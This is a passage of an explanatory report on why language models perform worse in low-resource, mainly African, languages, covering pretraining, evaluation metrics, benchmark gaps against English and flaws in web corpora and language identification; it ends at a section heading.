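# Why language technology works worse in low-resource languages, and how far language-specific pretraining closes the gap

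## What language models are and what makes a language low-resource

Language technology is software that works with human language, for example by translating, transcribing speech, answering questions, or sorting texts by topic or tone. Nearly all of it now runs on language models, which are programs that learn the patterns of a language from very large amounts of text. Language technology works best for English and a few other languages. For most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, it works badly or does not exist.

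A sentiment classifier is a program that labels a short text positive, neutral or negative. Companies use these programs to track what customers feel about a product, and social scientists use them to study opinion. *AfriSenti* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2023), a collection of labelled tweets in 14 African languages, includes this tweet in Hausa, a language with about 77 million speakers in Nigeria, Niger and the countries around them: "Aunt rahma i luv u wallah irin totally dinnan". Native speakers marked it as positive. A classifier may well do the same, but quite possibly on the basis of "luv" alone, because it was trained on so little Hausa. It would lose its best clue if the English words were replaced with Hausa ones. The web text used to train one multilingual model, XGLM, contains nearly 8,000 times as much English as Hausa, according to figures in *Natural language processing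 for African languages* (Adelani, 2025).

### From raw text to a classifier

A language model works with numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts the text into pieces, called tokens, and numbers them. It usually keeps common words whole but splits rare ones, so "unfriendliness" might become "un", "friend", "li" and "ness". The tokenizer's set of possible tokens comes from a sample of text, so words from a language that rarely appears in that sample tend to be split into many short tokens.

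Next, developers pretrain the model by feeding it ordinary, unlabeled text and setting it a guessing task whose answers are already in the text. For BERT, an early and influential model, they hid 15% of the word pieces at random and had the model fill the blanks from the words on both sides. After each batch of guesses, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right answers more likely. To fill the blank in "the soup was ___, so we sent it back", it helps if the model has learned, without labels, something like the fact that sending back soup is a complaint. A sentiment classifier later draws on that information.

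BERT and its relatives are encoder models. They turn a text into a representation, a list of numbers that other software can use to classify or label the text. Much of the work on African languages starts from XLM-R, an encoder pretrained on web text in 100 languages. Models that cover this many languages are called massively multilingual models.

Models in the GPT series instead predict the next token from only the preceding ones. They are called generative because they write text by repeating this step. The first GPT had 117 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. T5 uses a third design, which joins an encoder to a decoder that produces text. According to Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, purely generative models have become the more common kind, and researchers increasingly recast classification tasks as text generation.

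To turn an encoder into a sentiment classifier, a developer adds one small layer on top and trains the whole model on tweets that people have labelled. This second stage is called fine-tuning. The encoder turns a tweet into a list of several hundred numbers. The new layer multiplies them by its own weights and adds up the results to give one raw score per class, such as 2.0 for positive, 0.5 for neutral and −1.0 for negative. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total, giving 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. The penalty for the tweet is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, which is 0.24 if the tweet was positive and 3.24 if it was negative. Training adjusts the weights in both the encoder and the new layer to reduce this penalty over all the labelled tweets.

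Generative models as large as GPT-3 are awkward to fine-tune, so users instead describe the task in a prompt and the model writes the answer. The prompt includes a few worked examples in few-shot prompting and none in zero-shot prompting.

This approach requires plenty of raw text in a language for pretraining and labelled examples for fine-tuning. Labelled examples from another language can partly make up for missing ones. If the encoder was pretrained on both English and Hausa, fine-tuning it on English tweets often makes it better at Hausa tweets too, an effect known as cross-lingual transfer. Testing also requires labelled examples in the language itself, and these are harder to replace. Adelani points out that developers typically evaluated multilingual models only on English and other high-resource languages because no labelled data existed for the rest, so Yoruba could be among a model's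 listed languages without anyone knowing how well the model handled it.

### Scoring a classifier

Accuracy, the share of texts that a classifier labels correctly, is the obvious measure, and it misleads when one class dominates. Suppose 100 test tweets of which 60 are negative, 30 neutral and 10 positive, and a classifier that sorts them like this:

| | Classifier: negative | Classifier: neutral | Classifier: positive | Total |
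|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly negative | 54 | 6 | 0 | 60 |
| Truly neutral | 9 | 20 | 1 | 30 |
| Truly positive | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |

It gets 54 + 20 + 4 = 78 right, an accuracy of 78%. Now look at the positive class. Precision is the share of the tweets the classifier labels positive that really are positive: 4 of 5, or 0.80. Recall is the share of the truly positive tweets that it finds: 4 of 10, or 0.40. F1 combines the two as

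$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

and comes to 0.533, nearer the weaker of the two figures. The same sums give 0.678 for neutral and 0.857 for negative. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.689. Each class counts equally, however few tweets it has, so the six positive tweets that the classifier missed pull the figure well below the accuracy.

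A program that labels every tweet negative shows the difference between accuracy and macro-F1 more clearly. Its accuracy is 60%, but its macro-F1 is 0.25, because its F1 is 0.75 on the negative class and zero on the other two. Some researchers instead report a weighted F1, which counts each class in proportion to its size. The classifier in the table has a weighted F1 of 0.771. A weighted score from one study therefore can't be compared with a macro score from another, even on the same tweets.

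### Six classes of language

Researchers have long called languages with little data "low-resource" without specifying how little. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted 2,485 languages into six groups by how much they had of the two kinds of data described above. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by the number of datasets in two professional catalogues, LDC and ELRA, counting each dataset as one whatever its size.

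| Class | Name | What its languages have | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Left-Behinds | Almost nothing | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Warlpiri, Dahalo |
| 1 | The Scraping-Bys | Some text, hardly any labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Cherokee, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | The Hopefuls | A small set of labelled datasets | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | The Rising Stars | A strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Afrikaans |
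| 4 | The Underdogs | Much text, somewhat less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Dutch, Korean |
| 5 | The Winners | Abundant text and labelled data | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, French |

Joshi and colleagues compare two national languages, Dutch and Somali. Dutch has about 29 million native speakers and Somali about 18 million, which is not a huge difference. But Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 entries in the catalogues, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two entries.

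The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's resources. Counting second-language speakers, Hausa has some 77 million, Amharic 57 million and Yoruba 46 million, yet all three are in class 2 along with Irish and Maltese, which have far fewer.

The number of people who speak a language is only loosely related to the number of models available for it. Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy*, counted the models for each language on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, and fitted a line relating the number of models to the number of speakers on logarithmic scales. Among languages with at least one model, the number of speakers accounted for about 30% of the variation. On the fitted line, a language with ten times as many speakers has only about twice as many models. Breton, with roughly 200,000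 speakers, has as many models as Igbo, with 31 million.

State backing seems to matter more. When Occhini and colleagues ranked languages by number of models, the count began to fall much faster after rank 116, and nearly all the languages above that point were official languages of a state or an international body. They acknowledge that a model on Hugging Face is evidence of effort, not quality. Money also plays a part. Ranathunga and de Silva (2022), in *Some Languages are More Equal than Others*, found a moderate correlation (0.56) between the size of a language's Wikipedia and the economic output they attributed to its speakers.

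The six classes are less precise than they look in the table. Ranathunga and de Silva objected that both catalogues charge fees, which excludes researchers with little money and therefore their languages. When they added the datasets on Hugging Face, 87 languages changed class, 84 of them upwards. Welsh went from 1 to 3 and Azerbaijani from 1 to 4. Sinhala was listed twice, in class 0 as "Sinhala" and in class 1 as "Sinhalese".

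Adelani made a different criticism, that Wikipedia is a poor proxy for the text a model can train on, because XLM-R and its successors learn from web crawls. He reclassified African languages by the amount of crawled text, with each boundary ten times higher than the last. Amharic, Swahili and Somali rose to class 3, Somali from class 1. Hausa and Yoruba stayed in class 2, while Wolof and Setswana dropped to class 1.

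Still, a language's original Joshi class partly predicts how well models understand it. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five models the same articles in different languages and asked the same questions, with all answers in English, so that only the language of the article varied. Across 16 languages, the lower the Joshi class, the worse the answers tended to be relative to English (a rank correlation of −0.59, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The sample is small, with only one language in class 0, and there were exceptions. Swahili, in class 2, lost less than Portuguese, which is in a higher class.

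### What the label leaves out

A second criticism is that even careful counts of data miss most of what a low-resource language lacks. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 research papers on such languages and found no agreed definition of the term. Lack of data was the most common criterion. Others were a lack of software, money, trained researchers or native speakers, a language's exclusion from schools and government, and its speakers' lack of any say in what gets built.

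Cherokee and Kalaallisut are both in class 1, but they lack different things. Cherokee is endangered, with around 2,000 speakers, yet its digital support is fairly good. Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, has about 50,000 speakers and schools that teach in it, but weaker digital support. More text would help Kalaallisut much more than Cherokee, whose scarcest resource is speakers. Nigatu and colleagues conclude that researchers should name the missing resource instead of only calling a language "low-resource".

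These shortages also cause one another. Adelani traces the lack of African text back to colonial governments that suppressed local languages and to the independent states that followed, which kept European languages for education and administration. Some schools still punish pupils for speaking their own language. People who never learn to write a language put little of it on the web, and those who do write it may lack a keyboard or spell-checker for its proper spelling. Muhammad and colleagues also lacked tools when they collected tweets, because Amharic was the only African language that Twitter's search interface could identify. For the other languages, they had to combine searches by location with lists of common words, many of which they first had to compile, and in some languages native speakers then sorted the results by hand.

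Even when researchers study a language, institutions affect whether their work produces resources that others can use. Ranathunga and de Silva reviewed the published research on Sinhala and found that only about 11% of the papers had released their data publicly. Two groups had separately started building the same lexical database, but neither finished, and neither version is available now.

The 2025 review *Overcoming Data Scarcity in Generative Language Modelling for Low-Resource Languages* therefore proposes counting a language as low-resource when it lacks any combination of data, computing power and expert researchers. This definition is more accurate than the data classes but much harder to measure. The data classes are still more useful for judging what pretraining can do, because pretraining requires text. The wider definition explains why the text is missing and why a better model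 may leave much of the problem unsolved.

*Beyond Good Intentions* (Ousidhoum, Zambare and Abdalla, 2026) reviews a hand-picked set of 100 papers on multilingual and low-resource work. Of these, 55% named serving communities as a goal and 48% named reducing inequality, often with little evidence connecting a new dataset or model to either goal. A higher benchmark score does not show that speakers are better off, and few of the papers tested whether they were.

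### Why African languages are the main test case

Africa has over 2,000 languages, 75 of them with at least a million speakers. Muhammad and colleagues call it the most linguistically diverse continent, and Adelani regards every indigenous language south of the Sahara as low-resource. None of the languages he surveyed is above class 2 in the original scheme; Afrikaans, in class 3, is the exception among African languages generally. The continent's languages also differ enough to make it hard for one method to handle them all. Amharic uses the Ge'ez script, Yoruba marks tone with accents, and a single Zulu word can express what takes several words in English.

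The other reason is that researchers there have built the datasets needed for checking. Masakhane, a grassroots organisation of African language researchers, pioneered what its members call participatory research, in which native speakers, translators, data curators and evaluation specialists work together from the start of a project. It began with machine translation. Adelani and other members then made test sets for 21 African languages in translation and in named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a text). They limited each test set to a few thousand sentences because human annotation is expensive. Members also worked on AfriSenti, and Masakhane's datasets now cover news classification and question answering.

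## How large the gap is and how it is measured

Researchers can use test sets in African languages to measure how badly language models perform in them. Papers usually report a model's score in each language and its gain over an earlier model, but neither figure is enough to calculate how much worse the model does in that language than in English.

### The language gap

The language gap is the score in a reference language, usually English, minus the score in another language on the same task and the same items. When a developer changes the model, the share of the gap closed is

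$$1 - \frac{\text{gap after the change}}{\text{gap before the change}}$$

If a classifier has a macro-F1 of 80 out of 100 in English and 50 in Hausa, the gap is 30 points. If a larger model scores 60 in Hausa, Hausa speakers have a better classifier, but the share of the gap closed also depends on the larger model's English score. If English stays at 80, the gap falls to 20 and the share closed is a third. If English rises to 90, the gap is still 30 and the share closed is zero. If English rises to 95, the gap grows to 35 and the share closed is −0.17.

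This happens with real models, such as Google's open model Gemma 2, which comes in versions with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. On a test in 14 African languages, described below, the smaller version averages 39.6 and the larger 43.5. In English they score 70.0 and 80.6, so the gap between English and the African languages widens from 30.4 points to 37.1.

The English score also has to be current. A developer who adapts a model only to Hausa may find that this closes a third of the gap with the original model's English score. But if English speakers have since moved to a better model, the gap between what the two groups can use may not have shrunk.

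A small gap can also mean that a model fails in every language. *AfrIFact* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a document supported a claim, refuted it or did not settle the matter, in English and ten African languages. Without worked examples, one open model was right 33% of the time in English and 33% of the time, on average, in the African languages, which is no better than guessing among the three answers. Reports of a gap should therefore include both scores.

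### English against African languages

*AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) combines 22 datasets into one benchmark, which in its current version covers 64 African languages and 15 tasks, including tagging parts of speech, sorting texts by topic, translation, summarising and school mathematics. In the one new dataset, the model has to restore the missing accents and tone marks in sentences in Yoruba, Igbo, Wolof, Fon or Ghomálá'.

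The study turned every task into a prompt for generative models. It tried five wordings of each prompt, or three where the model had to write longer text, and kept each model's best result. These scores are slightly higher than a user should expect, since a user doesn't know in advance which wording works best, and GPT-4o's scores on hate speech and mathematics varied a lot with the wording. For tasks with training data, the study also fine-tuned smaller models, mostly the African-focused encoder AfroXLMR.

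OpenAI's GPT-4o averaged 59.6 across all the tasks, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 58.5, and the best open model, Gemma 2 27B, 47.7. On the tasks that allowed a comparison, the fine-tuned models averaged 70.4, or 11.5 points more than the best generative model. The difference from GPT-4o was largest in named entity recognition, where AfroXLMR had an F1 of 84.6 and GPT-4o 40.7. GPT-4o was slightly ahead in topic classification and in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

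These averages mix accuracies, F1 scores and translation scores, so they are useful for little besides ranking models. Coverage is also uneven, with 60% of the languages appearing in fewer than five of the datasets. Because the averages cover only African languages, they can't be used to measure the gap with high-resource languages.

Ojo and colleagues made AfroBench-Lite, a smaller version of AfroBench with seven tasks in English and 14 African languages. Most of its tests use the same items, translated into each language. The Gemma 3 figures below come from the readiness report by Azime and colleagues, which adds results for newer models on AfroBench-Lite.

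| Model | English | African average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B (open) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 79.5 | 52.6 | 26.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |

(The introduction to *AfroBench* gives gaps of more than 25 points for GPT-4o and more than 40 for Gemma 2 27B, which do not match the scores in its own tables.)

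Gemma 2 27B is 4.5 points behind GPT-4o in English but 22.5 points behind in the African languages. Someone choosing between them on an English test would think the open model was nearly as good, but a Yoruba speaker would find it much worse. Gemma 3 closes 27% of the gap with the same number of parameters as Gemma 2 27B and about the same English score.

The gap also depends on the task. For GPT-4o it is 6 points in topic classification and 8 in intent classification (working out what a user wants from a request such as "play music"). It is 23 points in judging whether one sentence follows from another, 25 in general knowledge, 27 in translation and 32 in mathematics. A model can often find the topic of a sentence from a few words it recognises, but one misunderstood word can change the answer to a maths problem.

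Some of the gap comes from the prompt. In one Yoruba problem, Ryan plants two flowers a day for 15 days and five do not grow. GPT-4o answered 30 when given no worked examples, but subtracted the five and answered 25 when given eight. Examples raised its average in African-language mathematics from 49.8 to 54.7, but lowered Gemini 1.5 Pro's average over all tasks from 56.2 to 49.9. So the prompt can move a score by several points in either direction, which is less than any gap in the table.

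### Africa against other regions

English is an extreme comparison, because no other language has so much text. Another way to judge Africa's position is to compare it with other regions. The readiness report reprints regional averages from a benchmark called mSTEB. All of its tasks use FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in 200 languages. The models have to name the language of a text, pick its topic, answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and translate. These are the averages for everything except translation:

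| Region | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 61.4 | 69.6 | 77.5 |
| Americas and Oceania | 74.3 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Southeast Asia | 76.0 | 81.5 | 85.5 |
| South Asia | 79.8 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Western, northern and southern Europe | 89.7 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| East Asia | 92.3 | 93.6 | 93.3 |

Africa ranks last for all three models, and on each task separately. GPT-4o misidentified the language of one in five African texts, against about one in fifty in western Europe. Its translation scores for the two directions were 46.2 and 32.0 in Africa, and 66.2 and 56.9 in western Europe. If anything, the averages overstate how well the models do in Africa, because the reading questions exist in only 122 languages, and those left out are unlikely to be the ones that models handle best.

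Using the same sentences everywhere makes the languages comparable, but a bad translation in FLORES-200 can damage a language's scores on all four tasks at once. The study by da Silva and Eicher, who built their own collection of translated articles, is somewhat reassuring. When they ranked languages by how much worse models performed than in English, the order was similar on their articles and on a test made from FLORES-200 (rank correlation about 0.79).

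### What newer models have changed

The models discussed so far date from 2024 and 2025. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, August 2026) tests 53 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, in 30 languages. Its main test is round-trip translation. A model translates an English sentence into a language such as Kinyarwanda, then translates the result back into English in a separate request. Three other models compare the two English sentences and rate how much of the meaning survived. *M-GATE* converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

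The advantage of this method is that the judges only have to read English. On a sample of 300 round trips, their average rating correlated at 0.78 with the average rating from three professional linguists, and agreement was about as good for low-resource languages as for the others. The method's weakness is that the same model translates in both directions, so two mistakes can cancel out, and a good score does not guarantee that a Rwandan would accept the Kinyarwanda sentence in the middle.

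Burkert and colleagues used the same 100 English sentences for every language and based their headline results on the 50 hardest. The average score over all models was 0.88 for German and 0.87 for French, but 0.31 for Guarani, 0.30 for Quechua and 0.29 for Fijian. They also sorted the languages into three tiers by resources and plotted the scores against the models' release dates. Between the oldest and the newest models, the average rose from 0.33 to 0.51 for the low-resource tier and from 0.82 to 0.85 for the high-resource tier. The gap therefore fell from 0.49 to 0.34, or by about 31%.

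High-resource scores are close to the top of the scale and had little room to rise, so the gap was bound to narrow somewhat. One way to allow for this is to compare each tier's shortfall from a perfect score. The shortfall fell from 0.18 to 0.15 (17%) in the high-resource tier and from 0.67 to 0.49 (27%) in the low-resource tier. Low-resource languages are improving faster on this measure too, though the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

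The best recent models score about 0.74 in low-resource languages, 0.11 below the high-resource average of 0.85. This comparison understates the gap, since the best models are probably above average in German and French too.

The trend is uncertain because it compares different models, not successive versions of one, and few of them date from before 2025. It is also weak evidence about African languages, since only two of the ten languages in the low-resource tier, Kinyarwanda and Tigrinya, are African. Burkert and colleagues chose languages with a settled spelling and an official body that sets the standard, and many African languages have neither. Languages without them probably do worse than the tier's average.

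Two other studies from 2026 tested recent models on African languages directly. Buzaaba, Dione and colleagues (2026), in *AfriSUD*, had native speakers mark up the grammar of sentences in nine languages. For each word they recorded its part of speech, which other word it depends on, and the kind of dependency, such as subject or object. The researchers then gave models the bare sentences. The table shows the percentage of words that each model got right, with five worked examples for the generative models:

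| Model | Part of speech | Dependency | Dependency and its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 52.8 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.8 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.7 | 73.0 | 59.2 |
| Stanza | 88.4 | 84.4 | 77.5 |

Buzaaba and colleagues trained Stanza, a conventional parser, separately for each language on at most about a thousand sentences. It still beats the best generative model, though newer models have come much closer in tagging parts of speech.

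The main results include no English scores, so the gap can't be calculated from them. Part of the shortfall also comes from the labelling scheme rather than the language, because the scheme differs from the better-known Universal Dependencies. When given no examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro attached possessives to the right word 65% of the time but never gave them the scheme's own label. A linguist fluent in Yoruba but new to the scheme would also lose marks. Even trained annotators disagree on some words. Two of them, working separately, gave the same dependency and label for 76% of the words in Kinyarwanda and 95% in Runyankore.

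In *AfrIFact*'s fact-checking tests, GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the open models in every setting. Across the models, scores were consistently higher in English than in the African languages, and Wolof, Twi and Yoruba were among the weakest. Worked examples greatly helped some of the open models, and three were enough to raise one model's score from 34% to 77%. Tested only without examples, that model would have appeared not to know Hausa or Igbo, when it had misunderstood the task.

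### Gaps that come from the test

A testing mistake can create or hide a gap. In the readiness report's newer results, Meta's Llama 4 has a gap of 11.7 points on AfroBench-Lite, compared with 19.1 for GPT-4o. Llama 4 solved 97.6% of the mathematics problems in English, but it scored 25.0% on the English reading questions and 11.2% on English general knowledge. The reading and general knowledge questions each offer four answers, so picking at random would give about 25%. Most likely, the scoring program misread Llama 4's answers.

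GPT-4.1's gap between English and African languages is 14.0 points, about a quarter smaller than GPT-4o's, but mostly because its English scores are lower. The English average fell by four points, while the African average rose by one, from 66.0 to 67.0. On general knowledge, the English score fell from 88.0 to 71.4.

*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) examined MGSM, a widely used set of 250 school mathematics problems that people translated from English into ten other languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of them in English and 95.2% in Swahili, but only 80.0% in French. French has far more text than Swahili, so the model was unlikely to be the cause of the low French score.

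Some of the translations were wrong. In one problem, every second glass costs 60% of the full price, but the German version applies that price to every additional glass, which changes the total. Another translation changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models still solved the problem as intended.

The scoring program also introduced errors. It searched a model's reply for the last number after a word such as "Answer", deleted commas and treated a full stop as a decimal point, which works for English. But a French reply may write two thousand as "2.000", which the program read as 2. Bengali replies often used Bengali digits, and Gemma 3 27B scored 45.2% in Bengali largely for that reason.

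Peter and colleagues wrote a more flexible program for reading the answers. They also looked for translated problems that most of the strong models had got wrong and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again. If the models still failed, the team repeated the process or reworded the English original. In total they changed 22 of the English problems, most of which were ambiguous.

For GPT-5 in French, the better program alone raised the score from 80.0% to 90.0%, and the corrected problems took it to 98.4%. English rose to 99.6%, so the gap shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems. Gemma 3 27B went from 45.2% to 91.2% in Bengali. The strongest models now did about equally well in all 11 languages. The results for smaller models are less cheerful, as this comparison of French and Swahili, calculated from the published scores, makes clear:

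| Model | French gap before | French gap after | Swahili gap before | Swahili gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

In French, nearly all of the gap came from the test. In Swahili, the three smaller models kept most of their gap, and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, still scored more than 18 points lower than in English. The paper's title suggests that the gap may not exist, which is about right for French and for the strongest models on this test.

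The corrections may also have gone too far, because retranslating a problem until the models can solve it removes errors but may make the wording easier. The test is now too easy to separate the best models. If a model gets 99% in English and 98% in Swahili, a harder test might still show a difference, as Peter and colleagues acknowledge. Swahili is the only African language in the set, and it has far more text than most other African languages.

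Similar faults might explain part of the gap in AfroBench, whose mathematics test extends MGSM to more African languages. GPT-4o's gap on that test is 31.5 points. The corrections removed 16.4 points from GPT-5's French gap, the worst case among the strongest models. If the African versions were as faulty as the French one, and the faults lowered GPT-4o's score as much as GPT-5's, they would explain about half of GPT-4o's gap and leave about 15 points that come from the language. This is only a rough bound.

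### Different tests for different languages

Subtracting a score in one language from a score in another measures the gap only if the two tests are equally hard. Many tests for low-resource languages use text by native speakers instead of translations, because researchers wanted natural text. This makes them better tests of the language, but their scores are harder to compare with scores in other languages.

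For the second task in *M-GATE*, linguists wrote sentences in each language with and without grammatical errors, designed to fool models, and the researchers kept the hardest 100 per language. Most models did better than chance in Kinyarwanda and Nepali, while nearly all were at or below chance in Japanese and Polish. The Japanese sentences were harder, so these results don't show that models know Kinyarwanda better than Japanese. Burkert and colleagues warn against comparing languages on this task and recommend it only for comparing models within a language.

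*AfrIFact* includes both kinds of test, so their results can be compared. One part consists of health documents that translators put from English into the ten African languages. The other consists of news and encyclopedia articles on local culture, different in each language, with claims about them written by native speakers. In one task, a program has to find the sentences in a document that bear on a claim. The researchers scored it from 0 to 1 by how high it ranked the right sentences.

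On the local articles, BM25, which ranks sentences mainly by the words they share with the claim, scored 0.80 in Shona and 0.75 in English. BM25 is not trained on either language, so the Shona lead must come from the documents and claims. On the translated health documents, it scored 0.43 in Shona and 0.78 in English.

Even a method without any training had a large gap on the translated test, 0.40 on average over the ten languages. The language models that Azime and colleagues tried on this task had similar gaps, from 0.34 to 0.44. One probable reason is that annotators wrote the health claims in English with the English document in front of them and reused its wording. Translators then translated the claims and documents separately, and could easily choose different words for the same thing. A translated test is therefore not always equally hard in every language, even though its content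 is the same.

The same problem affects the sentiment data that later sections rely on. For AfriSenti, Muhammad and colleagues collected different tweets in each language, and different people labelled them. If a model scores 80 in Hausa and 65 in another language, the Hausa tweets may be clearer or their labels more consistent. The scores can show whether one model beats another in Hausa, but subtracting a Hausa score from an English score on different tweets does not measure the gap between the languages.

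### Changing only the language of the text

The study by da Silva and Eicher comes closest to a controlled experiment, because it changes only the language of the article. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. On the more demanding questions, the five models averaged 0.456 with the English article and 0.078 less, a drop of about 17%, when the article was in a lower-resource language. All five scored lower. The drop was slightly larger for articles published after a model's training data ended, so memorisation of the English articles can't be the whole explanation.

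Most of this loss came from moving the article out of English, and less than a quarter was specific to low-resource languages. The models lost 0.061 when the article was in Portuguese, which has plenty of text. The average loss over the 16 lower-resource languages, counting each equally, was 0.077, so moving from Portuguese to these languages added only 0.016.

The scoring method may exaggerate that first step. A model that reads an English article can copy words from it into its answer, and the reference answer is likely to contain the same words. A model that reads the article in Portuguese or Swahili has to translate into English, and it loses points if it chooses a synonym. Consistent with this, the largest losses came on questions that asked for facts stated directly in the text or a reorganisation of them, not on those that needed the most interpretation.

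The gap also depended on the questions. A language model wrote most of them, but people wrote some to test readers' understanding of the articles. On the human-written questions the gap was 0.152, almost twice as large. In a separate check, people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language the model had read. When they had a preference, they chose the answer based on the higher-resource language 61.6% of the time.

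## How scarce and uneven text weakens a model

If a model's answers get worse when only the language of a text changes, the most likely reason is that its developers trained it on less text in that language. The web has very little text in most languages. Automatic filters discard or mislabel much of it, and what remains covers a narrow range of subjects.

### How little text there is

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies billions of public web pages and gives the copies away. One snapshot from early 2025 is 43.37% English, 4.52% French, 0.20% Hindi and 0.0009% Yoruba, according to *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025). That is about 48,000 English pages for every Yoruba page, although Yoruba has some 46 million speakers.

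*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) is a pretraining collection of about 5 billion documents in languages other than English, built from 96 web snapshots. It has a separate body of text for each of 1,868 pairings of a language with a script. In their readiness report, Azime and colleagues calculated that 13.3% of the documents are in Russian and about 7% in French. All African languages together make up less than 0.5%. African languages are somewhat better represented on Wikipedia, with 53 of the 341 active editions, but those editions hold under 5% of the articles.

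FineWeb2 has 1.7 billion words of Icelandic, which has about 300,000 speakers. It has 570 million words of Swahili and 240 million of Amharic, which has 57 million speakers. Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Zulu are not among its 80 largest corpora. Middle High German is among them, with 506 million words, about twice as many as Amharic. Nobody has spoken Middle High German since about 1500, so that corpus almost certainly consists mostly of something else.

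### Losses between the web and the model

Web pages rarely carry reliable language labels, so corpus builders sort them with a language identifier, a program that guesses the language from short sequences of letters and gives each guess a confidence score. If the program has no label for a language, pages in that language are either dropped or labelled as another language. In *Quality at a Glance* (2021), Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues found that much of the text labelled Shona in mC4, a widely used web collection, is really Kinyarwanda, and much of the text labelled Hawaiian is Twi.

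Penedo and colleagues chose an identifier with 1,880 labels, which reduces this problem but leaves a harder one. Precision, the share of pages under a label that really belong there, depends heavily on how common the language is:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{x \cdot \text{recall}}{x \cdot \text{recall} + (1-x) \cdot \text{fpr}}$$

Here *x* is the language's share of the web, recall is the share of its pages that the identifier finds, and fpr (the false positive rate) is the share of all other pages that the identifier wrongly gives that label. Suppose the identifier has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of one in a thousand for every language. A million pages from the 2025 snapshot include about nine in Yoruba. The identifier finds eight or nine of them but also labels about 1,000 other pages as Yoruba, so less than 1% of the resulting corpus is Yoruba. With the same error rates, the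 Hindi corpus is 66% Hindi and the English corpus 99.9% English. For at least half of the Yoruba corpus to be Yoruba, the identifier would have to mislabel fewer than nine pages in a million as Yoruba.

After language identification, Penedo and colleagues had 2 terabytes of text labeled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana with about a million native speakers. That amount was implausible, given that the whole finished collection is 20 terabytes. When they checked, most of it was English and German.

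They already had a check that should have caught this. Each document had to contain at least two of the language's most common words, such as "the" and "of" in English. But they had compiled the Dagbani list from the Dagbani Wikipedia, where editors often paste in English articles to translate later, so the list was full of English words. After they removed the English articles and made a new list, the check discarded more than 99% of the "Dagbani" text.

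For languages with little data, the team added another filter. They listed words that occur almost only in one language and dropped documents that contained none of them, unless the web address suggested the right language. In roughly a third of about 1,900 languages, more than 10% of the documents contained no such word. Native speakers then checked 2,000 documents in each of three languages:

| Language | Genuine before the filter | Genuine after the filter |
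|---|---|---|
| Bavarian | 69.5% | 94.9% |
| Gilaki (northern Iran) | 2.1% | 27.2% |
| Moroccan Arabic | 1.8% | 4.1% |

FineWeb2's Moroccan Arabic corpus has 2.4 million documents, more than any other African corpus in the dataset. If 4.1% of them are genuine, as in the sample, only about 100,000 are in Moroccan Arabic. This estimate is rough because the sample contained just 35 genuine documents, but even if the true number were three times as large, the great majority of the corpus would be mislabelled. The share of African text in FineWeb2 is therefore probably smaller than the document counts suggest.

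Stricter filtering can help, though it leaves less text to train on. Penedo and colleagues trained small models on the same data, filtered at different confidence thresholds. In Swahili, discarding 64% of the documents raised the model's average test score from 8.8 to 10.9, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect. For Russian and Arabic, discarding about 5% was enough.

Removing text in the wrong language can leave little that is usable. Kreutzer and colleagues applied a stronger language identifier to CCAligned, a collection of sentence pairs in English and another language. The share of Oromo pairs in the right languages rose from 2% to 33%, but the identifier also threw out half of the good pairs. The Oromo corpus shrank from 22,000 pairs to about 1,000, of which a few hundred were good.

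Deduplication, which keeps one copy of any near-identical documents, usually improved the models, but the size of the benefit had no clear relation to how much data a language had. FineWeb2 also applies the same 50-word minimum to documents in every language. Zulu has long compound words, so this limit probably excludes longer messages in Zulu than in English.

### An audit of 205 corpora

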